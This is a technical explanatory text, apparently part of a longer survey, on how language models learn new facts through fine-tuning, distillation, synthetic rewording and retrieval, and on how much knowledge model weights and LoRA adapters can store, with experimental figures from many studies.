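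In recent distillation research, the student often writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, found that this works poorly for new facts. These methods usually reverse the formula above, so that each token's contribution depends on the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "Tromsø" a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.001. The original loss pushes up the student's score for that token with a strength of about 0.95. The reversed loss does so with a strength of only about 0.01, assuming the two models agree on the relative odds of all other tokens. The reversed loss is weakest on tokens to which the student gives low probability, and these carry most of the new information in a document.

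When the student writes the answers, it also can't practice the later parts of an answer until it has learned the earlier ones. For example, if the document gives a code as ABCD and the student begins with X, every later correction concerns how to continue from X. Cho and colleagues therefore let the teacher influence both the writing and the loss wherever the two models disagree strongly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of 20 research papers, with roughly 600 to 1,300 questions per paper, and scored its answers by word overlap with reference answers.

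| Llama 3.1 8B, questions about research papers | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.148 |
| Student writes, reversed loss | 0.390 |
| SFT on questions | 0.485 |
| Adaptive method | 0.558 |
| Original model with the paper in its input | 0.764 |

The best training method closed two thirds of the gap in test scores between a model without the paper and one with the paper in its context. Most of the test questions were machine-written, but that affects all five rows.

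### An uneven contest

In these comparisons, the trained model has to answer from memory, while the model with retrieval can look things up. The 2023 current-events test especially favored retrieval because each question came from a single passage that was also in the collection being searched.

A high score with retrieval is evidence that a model can search and read, but it doesn't measure how much the model's weights could have learned. That limitation doesn't matter to a developer who only wants correct answers. Retrieval can also help a model that knows nothing about a subject, including one whose developer filtered hazardous text out of its training data.

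A model trained on the facts needs less computation to answer each question because it reads only the question. In the tests by Rakotonirina and colleagues, a model with the document in its input had to process about 1,000 to 11,000 extra tokens per question, although a system can reduce this processing by saving its work between questions. If many people ask about the same few documents, the reduced computation may justify the training and some loss of accuracy.

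### Documents the search misses

A search can miss the right passage, and some misses are mathematically unavoidable. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n documents and asked how long the vectors must be if some question is to return each possible set of k documents. They proved that

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

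where d is the length of the vectors and 2γ is the smallest allowed gap between the scores of the right documents and the wrong ones. Each set needs its own question vector, these vectors can't be too close together, and only so many fit in d dimensions. With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible set of 100 requires at least 425 dimensions. For sets of 1,000, the minimum is 3,296, while the longest vectors in research use have about 4,096.

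Weller and colleagues then built a simple test from 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each question asked who liked a certain thing and had two correct profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the correct profiles among their top 100 results. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because it requires only about ten dimensions for pairs in a collection of this size. When they cut the collection to 46 profiles and adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough, yet real embedding models with far more dimensions still failed.

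Keyword search scored almost perfectly on the full test, but on the small version its score fell by almost 90% when the profiles used synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 profiles at once, but supplying every profile is impractical for a large collection. The test includes many overlapping pairs of profiles by design, so it exaggerates the problem for someone who only wants to find Marrack's biography.

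### Questions about the whole collection

A visitor might instead ask how many of the gallery's artists were born in Norway. No single passage contains the answer, and a system that retrieves four passages can't count forty artists. *From Local to Global* (2024) pointed out this limitation and proposed summarizing groups of related items in advance. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it with more than 13,000 questions about a collection of over 2,000 résumés. The questions involved counts, extremes and rankings, and 43% of them required more than 20 documents.

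The best existing system scored 1.51 out of 100. Luo and colleagues raised the score to 6.63 by retrieving whole documents, filtering out irrelevant ones and leaving the counting and sorting to ordinary software. Training the résumés into the weights is not an obvious solution either, because models are poor at combining facts they learned by fine-tuning. A database query would suit many of these questions better.

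### Passages that contradict the model

Retrieval can also return a wrong passage. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) altered passages by swapping names, shifting dates, or adding contradictions and distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly with the altered passages, and three Claude models answered 76–79%. Gemini scored 44.7% with no passage, so even the altered passages helped on average. But when the passage asserted a popular misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, accuracy was 15.0%.

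Telling Gemini to override a passage that conflicted with established facts raised its score on the altered passages from 63.0% to 73.5%. The same instruction could cause errors when the passage is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, as with a renamed software function or a revised vaccination age. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) therefore treats the choice between passage and memory as a matter of probability, based on how often passages in a particular system are correct and how reliable the model is on the fact in question. On questions the model could already answer, wrong passages misled it 20% of the time, compared with 70% under a method that pushes the model toward the passage when the two disagree. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) proposes a rule based on a score for how well the model can answer unaided. Above 0.7, the system relies on the model's memory, and below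 that it examines the passage.

### Using both

In the 2023 study, combining training with retrieval was usually less accurate than retrieval alone, even though the two methods fail in different ways. On current events, training on the passages lowered Mistral's accuracy with retrieval from 0.875 to 0.810 and Llama 2's from 0.585 to 0.326. Training on paraphrases recovered only part of the loss. On the older subjects, with retrieval, the trained models did worse than the originals in 17 of 30 comparisons and better in eight.

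One reason to look facts up is that fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to use facts in its input. *MixSD* (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts until they could recall nearly all of them, then tested them with the relevant facts placed among many others in the input. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 100% to 9% and Qwen3-8B's from 98% to 77%, although a 4-billion-parameter version improved from 84% to 96%. The proposed remedy builds each training answer by taking every token at random from either the original model with the fact in its input or the same model without it. With an even mix, Qwen3-8B learned 97% of the facts and still scored 98% on the same test.

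Kujanpää and colleagues also found that the training method determines whether combining fine-tuning with retrieval helps. With retrieval alone, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 86.8% on their four collections. SFT on questions about the documents lowered this to 83.1%, while self-distillation on the same questions raised it to 88.0%. The gain was larger on HotpotQA, where self-distillation raised Llama 3 8B's score with retrieval from 79.5% to 82.1% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 83.5% to 87.0%.

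A developer can also train a model to use search results. Kujanpää and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with irrelevant documents beside the right one, and sometimes with the right one missing. With retrieval, this raised the model's score on Reddit posts, which are easily confused with one another, from 78.6% to 82.4%. The training made little difference or slightly lowered the score on the other three collections, and it left the model worse at answering without documents.

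## How many times, and in how many wordings, must a fact appear?

Pretraining evidently gets facts into a model's weights, since models can name the birthplaces of thousands of people without retrieval. Fine-tuning uses the same algorithm and a very similar loss, but it differs from pretraining in how often a fact appears, how far apart its appearances are, and how much the wording varies.

### A gain that fades

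In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into its ordinary training text. The model saw 40 passages ten times in identical wording, another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, and the other 40 only once. Repeats came 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about four million tokens. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of phrases that completed sentences about the passages.

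The log-probability jumped after each exposure, peaked within a few dozen steps, and then sank until the next one. Each exposure left something behind, so the curve looked like a rising sawtooth. After the tenth exposure it only sank. Chang and colleagues tracked the share of the total gain that remained, and found that it fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

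change in the share remaining ≈ −a × log₁₀(later step ÷ earlier step)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26, so the model lost 14 to 26% of its peak gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. In a version of the model trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for exact sentences from the identical passages, and the fitted line reached zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. On that line, the model keeps 85% of the gain after 10 steps, 60% after 100, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the experiment ended about 1,500 steps after the exposures did.

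The number of mentions a model needs depends on how far apart they are. In the first section's example, the log-probability of "Tromsø" as Odile Marrack's birthplace had to rise from −6.9 to −0.7, a gain of 6.2, before the model named the town half the time. Suppose each mention adds 0.5, and 0.4 of that fades before the next mention. The model then needs about 62 mentions. If the mentions are closer together and only 0.3 fades, it needs 31. If they are so far apart that the whole 0.5 fades, no number of mentions is enough. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which the model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold. They suggest that it explains why models know so little about obscure subjects, though this remains a hypothesis. They measured probabilities and didn't ask the model to answer questions, so their results don't show how many exposures a model needs before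 it states a fact.

A version of the model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion. Larger models did gain more, with the 7-billion-parameter model ahead of one with a billion parameters. The most heavily trained version forgot identical passages more slowly, but only because its learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was lower by then. The advantage disappeared when all versions trained at the same rate.

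Models forgot passages after less further training text when batches were smaller, meaning each training step contained less text. With batches a sixteenth of the usual size, the gain from identical passages vanished after about 3 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. The difference in steps was much smaller, about 11,000 against 25,000, so the difference in tokens comes mostly from each step containing less text. A fine-tune with small batches can therefore include less other material between two mentions of a fact before the gain from the first mention is lost.

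Identical passages produced larger gains than paraphrased ones, but those gains usually faded faster, and the two groups had reached a similar level by step 2,000. Repeating identical passages also improved results more on the exact training sentences than on reworded versions, a gap that almost disappeared with paraphrased passages.

Fading can't be the main reason small fine-tunes fail. The PaLM experiment repeated each fact many times at short intervals, but in only one wording.

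### Memorized but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, isolated the effect of wording. They invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch only on their biographies. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, to teach the question format, and tested them on the other half.

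When each person had one biography, the model could reproduce the facts in it with over 99% accuracy, yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. Using a model more than five times as large and showing it the biographies 1,350 times did not help.

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
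|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

The training settings were the same in each run, so the improvement came from the variety of the text. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and tested how early a probe could read each fact from their internal activity. When a model had trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. After training on five wordings per person with the sentences shuffled, the probe could read all six facts almost as soon as the person's name appeared.

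Suppose every text about Marrack says that she studied in Bergen, first exhibited in 1998 and was born in Tromsø, in that order. A model can then learn to produce "Tromsø" in response to the whole preceding sequence, which is missing from a bare question about her. In the associative memory described earlier, this means the fact is stored under the wrong key. Shuffling the order of the facts helps because her name becomes the only part of the text that reliably predicts the town.

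Not every fact needs to appear in many wordings. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about the rest. They compare the first group to celebrities, about whom the web has many differently worded texts. A real pretrained model has already been trained on texts about many celebrities, so it may store a new fact more usefully than these models did. However, the paper cites later work that found the same problem in Llama 7B.

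The timing of the questions mattered too. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the biographies from the start, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each biography had only one wording. The same questions barely helped when they came after the biographies, because by then the model had already stored the facts in a form it couldn't use.

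### Writing out what a text implies

A company's manuals may state each fact only once, so someone has to write more varied texts about it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* with an algorithm called EntiGraph. A language model lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then gets the document again with two or three of those entities and writes about how they are related in the document. The program repeats this for every pair and for many groups of three, and the target model trains on all the resulting texts. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document yields a lot of text, and each combination gives the writing model a different subject.

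The source was a collection of 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo turned it into 455 million tokens, 350 times as many. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for two passes over this text, with general web text making up a tenth of the training to limit forgetting. They then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the collection.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
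| Original model | 39.5% |
| Trained on the source documents | below 39.5% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Original model with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Each doubling of the amount of text added about the same number of points to accuracy. Accuracy rose much more slowly with plain paraphrasing, which the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. EntiGraph achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval (16.7 points out of 20.9), even though retrieval almost always found the right document. But this is a weak comparison, because Llama 3 8B didn't make good use of the retrieved documents. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the right document in its input.

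Training and retrieval also worked better together than either did alone, whereas in the 2023 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, training usually made retrieval less accurate. After instruction tuning, the EntiGraph model could also summarize articles from memory. When asked for longer summaries, it added mostly true claims, while a model trained on the source documents added mostly false ones.

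EntiGraph's texts contain no facts beyond those in the source, at least if the writing model sticks to it. To explain why they help, Yang and colleagues treat knowledge as a set of links between entities. Suppose one page of the gallery's archive says that Marrack studied under a certain painter, and another says that the painter taught in Bergen. A model trained on the archive memorizes both links but doesn't connect Marrack with Bergen, much like the models that failed two-step questions. A text about Marrack and Bergen states that connection outright. The share of links the model knows after training on t such texts is roughly

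p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the source states, and C is the share that it only implies. The implied links fall into groups, where μₖ is group k's share of the implied links and aₖ is the chance that one more text supplies a given link in that group. After 1,000 texts, the model will know 63% of a group's links if that chance is one in 1,000, but only 1% if it is one in 100,000. The model learns the likelier links first and the others much later, so for a long stretch the total grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. It then levels off at p + C, because rewriting can't add links that the source neither states nor implies.

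The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but sums of this kind can fit many smooth curves. Checking for the predicted plateau would test the formula better, but the experiment ended before reaching it.

### How much the recipe matters

A later paper, *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), examined whether a program has to decide what kinds of text to write. In Active Reading, the model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline, drawing an analogy or writing a quiz. It then carries out each proposal, and the results become its training text. The researchers compared this with simpler methods on obscure facts from Wikipedia and facts from companies' financial filings, generating about four billion words with each.

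| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia facts | Financial facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Trained on repeated source documents | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Trained on questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Original model with the document in its input | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Adding more paraphrases and questions stopped helping well before four billion words, but Active Reading was still improving at that point. A second version, in which the model was told what kind of test to expect, reached 66.3% on the Wikipedia facts, matching the original model when it was given the document. As with EntiGraph, this comparison makes the training look better than it is, because a 70-billion-parameter model given the document scored 90.6%. On the full financial test, which also requires calculation and reasoning, Active Reading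 scored 26.8%, compared with 44.4% for the original model given the document.

Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's advantage to variety, since its texts shared fewer phrases with one another. In their check of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered the most tested facts, yet the model learned less from them than from Active Reading. The texts don't have to come from a strong model, since the 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from its own texts than from those of a 70-billion-parameter model.

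Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, then questioned whether elaborate methods are necessary. They wrote seven fixed prompts, which ask a model to explain key concepts, draw a mind map, infer implications, write probing questions with answers, invent a case study, stage a discussion, and explain the text as a teacher would. Each prompt produced a seventh of the training text. They compared these prompts with earlier methods on three collections, and within each collection every method used the same amount of text.

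| Closed-book accuracy | 200 short passages | 265 articles and books | 609 articles, questions spanning several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 120 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 15 million tokens |
| Original model | 31.3% | 39.3% | 73.2% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 84.3% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% | 84.4% |
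| Seven prompts | 91.3% | 57.0% | 88.4% |

The first column is for Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two are for Llama 3 8B. Some of the seven prompts' leads are tiny: about ten questions out of 974 over Active Reading on the short passages, and 37 out of 4,609 over EntiGraph on the articles and books. But the EntiGraph figure comes from the original experiment, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the texts, while Tang and colleagues used a weaker model that costs about a fiftieth as much. The results make it hard to argue that EntiGraph's entity lists or Active Reading's custom study plans are essential, though they don't prove that the seven prompts are better.

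They also weaken the case against paraphrasing. On the short passages, paraphrases alone raised accuracy from 31.3% to 86.9%, close to the 91.4% the model scored with the passage in its input. This took about 4,000 tokens of new text per token of source, compared with about 30 when Yang and colleagues abandoned paraphrasing. A passage of about a hundred words also has fewer implied links to write out than a short book. Paraphrasing in very large amounts may therefore be enough for simple questions about short texts.

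Generated texts can also lose variety. An earlier method called SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the writing model, rewarding texts that improve the target model's test score. It did better than the seven prompts when each passage had only a few texts, but fell far behind with more, ending at 74.2% on the short passages. Its texts had become very repetitive. Using all seven prompts together also worked better than using any one alone. With 22 million tokens in each case, the full set reached 87.7%, and single prompts reached between 79.0% and 85.5%.

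### From a few thousand documents to all of Wikipedia

These successes involved small collections. Accuracy on the original facts dropped sharply when Lin and colleagues added training texts covering 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, even though the total was still less than 2% of Wikipedia.

They fixed this with two changes. They raised the learning rate thirtyfold, to a level more typical of pretraining, because they thought small updates kept the model from storing so many new facts. The larger updates damaged the model's existing knowledge, so they also mixed in much more general pretraining text. Across a series of runs, they kept training on the original documents at 5,000 steps while adding increasing numbers of steps on other Wikipedia articles and on general text, in equal amounts. The original documents made up 80% of the first run and 2.5% of the last, which had 200,000 steps.

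Adding general text protected old knowledge, as intended. Surprisingly, accuracy on the new facts also recovered. The last run put far more unrelated text between two mentions of the same fact, so accuracy should have fallen if spacing were all that mattered. The errors in the weaker runs were plausible. Asked who won a certain engineering award in 2010, the model from one of these runs answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Lin and colleagues don't know why general text helps a model learn new facts, and their main results don't separate its effect from the effects of the higher learning rate, the longer training and the extra Wikipedia material.

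With these settings, they generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles, or about 167,000 per article, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them four times, along with an equal amount of general text. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, ahead of the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama at 17.1%. It improved much less on questions about better-known facts, going from 64.3% to 68.5% on one trivia test, where the larger Llama scored 82.7%. The run used eight trillion tokens, more than all of Olmo 3's pretraining. At that scale, the number of facts an 8-billion-parameter model can hold may also limit how much it learns.

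### Millions of questions in a fine-tune

All these experiments used continued pretraining, so they leave open whether supervised fine-tuning could do the same with enough data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, tested this with one to five billion tokens of questions and answers. They started with 14 million questions drawn from Wikipedia. A language model then combined groups of three similar questions, along with related knowledge it supplied, into new questions. After filtering out bad ones, they had 71 million.

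| Qwen3 4B | SimpleQA | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.5% | 10.2% | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the first set of questions | 5.8% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| Enlarged set, no control over subjects | 6.0% | 12.1% | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Enlarged set, controlled spread | 8.0% | 16.4% | 21.6% | 31.8% |

In the PaLM experiment, which also used EntityQuestions, fine-tuning on about six thousand unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy. In this study, fine-tuning on millions of questions raised accuracy on EntityQuestions by six points, and accuracy improved on all six tests. Some of the gain probably came from bringing out facts the model had already learned, since it was a base model that had not been trained to answer questions. This is more likely for WebQuestions, which asks about common knowledge, than for SimpleQA, where the model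 still got 92% of the questions wrong.

The last row of the table depends on how widely the questions are spread across subjects. Li and colleagues represent each question as a point in space and define density as the number of tokens divided by the volume of a ball whose radius is the points' average distance from their center. They favored new questions far from the center when the density was too high and close to it when the density was too low. For the same amount of text, tightly clustered questions taught the model less, with a loss on the test answers up to 24.6% higher.

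They report that the best density lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ for models of every size they tested. A change of about 5% in the average distance covers this whole range, because the points have 384 coordinates and volume grows with the 384th power of the radius. The figures are specific to this way of representing questions, so a developer couldn't apply them directly to other data. The comparison with the uncontrolled set is more useful, because it suggests that extra questions do little good if they repeat the same subjects.

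### Volume, variety and learning rate

The name of the training stage doesn't reliably predict whether a model will learn. Continued pretraining on the source documents left Llama 3 8B worse than before, while training on questions and answers can work well. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues used the same training procedure on 28 million tokens of generated questions and answers about their collection. Accuracy came close to EntiGraph's, but generating the questions cost more than $5,000. Kujanpää and colleagues also found that SFT on questions taught their model far more than plain documents did.

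Volume and variety matter more, and they are hard to separate because a larger set of generated texts usually contains more wordings. The biography experiments come closest to separating them. Variety was decisive there, since 1,350 passes over one wording failed while five shuffled wordings worked. But in a model that has already been pretrained, variety doesn't have much effect without volume. Ten paraphrases per passage helped only modestly in the 2023 comparison, and the successful runs since then have used hundreds or thousands of generated tokens per source token.

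The evidence on learning rate is weaker. EntiGraph worked with half the rate that Lin and colleagues found too low for a larger collection, so a high rate isn't always necessary. A high rate probably matters when a model has to learn facts from a very large number of documents, and training then needs to include general text to limit the damage.

A 300-token biography of the painter Odile Marrack would need about 105,000 tokens of new text at EntiGraph's ratio, and 1.2 million at the ratio of the largest run with seven prompts. A customer who sends OpenAI 100 examples for fine-tuning provides roughly 125,000 tokens, about enough for one such biography at the lower ratio.

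## How many facts fit into a model, and into a small adapter?

A model needs room to store a new fact, however many rewordings of it appear in training. A pretrained model's weights might already be full, and many developers train only a small adapter instead of the whole model, which leaves even less room. The experiments on invented places suggest that interference causes more forgetting than lack of room does, but they don't show how much a model can hold.

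### Two bits per parameter

Researchers measure storage in bits. A fact with n equally likely answers carries log₂ n bits, so a birthplace that could be any of 200 cities carries 7.6 bits. In a 2024 installment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li again used invented people, adding a random gender to the facts about each one. The facts about each person carry 47.6 bits in total. The place of work adds no bits because the employer determines it.

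A partly learned fact counts as partly stored. If a model gives the right city a probability of 0.5, it is 1 bit short, so it has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the shortfall from the loss on only the tokens that state facts, then divided the total number of bits stored by the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, Odile Marrack's birthplace, which is about 20 bits, would take the equivalent of ten parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English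 textbooks combined. Other estimates of capacity are much lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

Models cannot always use the information they store. Models trained on a single wording per person stored nearly as much information per parameter as models trained on varied wordings, although earlier experiments had shown that models trained on a single wording can hardly answer questions about the people in their training data.

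Other training text can also use up capacity. When seven eighths of the tokens were junk, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts they saw 100 times. At 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker in front of the useful texts reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. These losses are hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that adding general text helped a model learn facts from Wikipedia. The difference may arise because their model had already been pretrained, so ordinary text contained less that was new to it.

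These figures make lack of room an unlikely explanation for the PaLM results. Six thousand facts at 20 bits each come to 120,000 bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 16 billion bits. Even if the model were full, the new facts would displace less than a thousandth of a percent of its contents. Yet after the PaLM model learned roughly six thousand new facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was 40 points lower.

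### What random strings measure

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known higher estimate. The researchers trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and nothing in one string helps a model predict another. They used larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

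This differs from the quantity Allen-Zhu and Li measured, because any training that makes a random string more predictable counts as memorization, even if the model cannot recite the string or answer a question about it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a third kind of test, on random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Figures for bits per parameter are therefore useful for little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

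### How a LoRA adapter works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common kind of small add-on. It freezes a weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor α is fixed. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers, whereas W contains d × k.

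A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. An adapter of rank 16 adds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. At 2 bits each, they could hold 262,144 bits, enough for about 26,000 facts of 10 bits each. The figure of 2 bits was measured in pretraining, on facts that appeared a thousand times, so this calculation only illustrates the scale.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using random strings as Morris and colleagues had. Most of their long training runs used a model with only 2.2 million parameters.

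| Part of the model trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

The borrowed constant was therefore about right, at least for random strings. On the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored more than four times as much as one of similar size on the attention layers. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training only the attention layers taught a model almost no new facts.

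Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network with random, untrained weights. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the network's output, most of these adapters stored only 2 to 7% more than the same adapters on the pretrained model. Pretraining evidently does little to reduce how much an adapter can store.

By their estimate, a rank-16 adapter on all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and can hold at least 80 million bits. That would be enough for 8 million facts of 10 bits each if the adapter could store facts as efficiently as random strings.

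### Room to spare

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues hid eight-digit codes among ordinary fine-tuning questions. There were 36 codes of 26.4 bits each, about 950 bits in all, and the adapter had 2.2 million parameters. After SFT, it stored 4.5 bits of a code that appeared three times, 18.9 bits of one that appeared 12 times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 48 times. The adapter's capacity was several thousand times what the codes required, so the slow learning was due to limited exposure. Reinforcement learning stored none of the codes, because the model never produced one by chance and so was never rewarded for one.

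In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used real facts. They attached a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, to the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it for ten epochs on 1 to 3,000 Unknown facts. In some runs they added paraphrases of each question, and in others HighlyKnown facts.

| Added for each new fact | 500 new facts learned | 3,000 new facts learned |
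|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 98% |
| One known fact | 99% | 92% |
| Ten known facts | 97% | 48% |
| One paraphrase | 99% | 97% |
| Ten paraphrases | 100% | 99% |

The adapter had nearly 2 million trainable parameters, so 3,000 facts of 20 bits each would have filled less than 2% of it. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the drop to 48% to slower learning. The test was also easy, because it reused the training questions word for word.

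The paper recommends mixing in facts the model already knows, because this generally gave the best balance between facts gained and facts lost. But Llama gained more facts than it lost in only two runs, both with 3,000 new facts and some known ones mixed in. Much of that apparent gain was simply the facts it had been taught, which made up 14% of the test questions in those two runs. Mistral 7B also gained more facts than it lost in four runs, but each of these taught only one new fact.

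Performance on outside benchmarks also fell. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, declined as the number of new facts grew, though they declined less with added paraphrases. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, dropped most clearly when the researchers added ten known facts or ten paraphrases for each new fact.

The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, but after training on ten new facts it never declined. It also began to give a few answers far too often. Before training, its most common answer was "Animalia", given 661 times. Afterward, it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times out of about 210,000. With 100 new facts, its answers were about as varied as before training, so the adapter running out of room can't have been the cause. Pletenev and colleagues blame very small training sets made up mostly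 of new facts.

An adapter with enough capacity can still fail if training uses that capacity badly. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained models to memorize a phone book. They found that average loss could be close to zero while a few difficult tokens remained improbable, and one wrong digit makes a phone number wrong. They therefore focused training on tokens to which the model still gave a probability below 0.5. With a rank-32 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of numbers recalled exactly from 47% to 96%. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary training had already reached 99.5% at the same rank.

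### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

An adapter does reach its limits on larger bodies of text. The standard early evidence comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems. The best adapter, at rank 256, solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had achieved after 4 billion tokens. In mathematics, the best scores were 29.3% for full fine-tuning and 20.3% for adapters. On a much smaller set of programming instructions, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning, but a rank-16 adapter still fell well short.

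The adapters also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After training on the 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on tests of common sense and science, compared with 61.7% for the model with the adapter. In mathematics, the difference almost disappeared at rank 256.

The adapter may have fallen behind in continued pretraining because it had too little capacity. A rank-256 adapter on a model of this size has about 640 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store only about a fifteenth of a bit per token of code.

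Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this idea more systematically, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate separately in each case. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, it learned more slowly, but its loss didn't level off at a fixed floor. Adapters matched full fine-tuning only when they were applied to the feed-forward layers and trained with a learning rate about ten times as high. Very large batches also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, whatever the adapter's rank.

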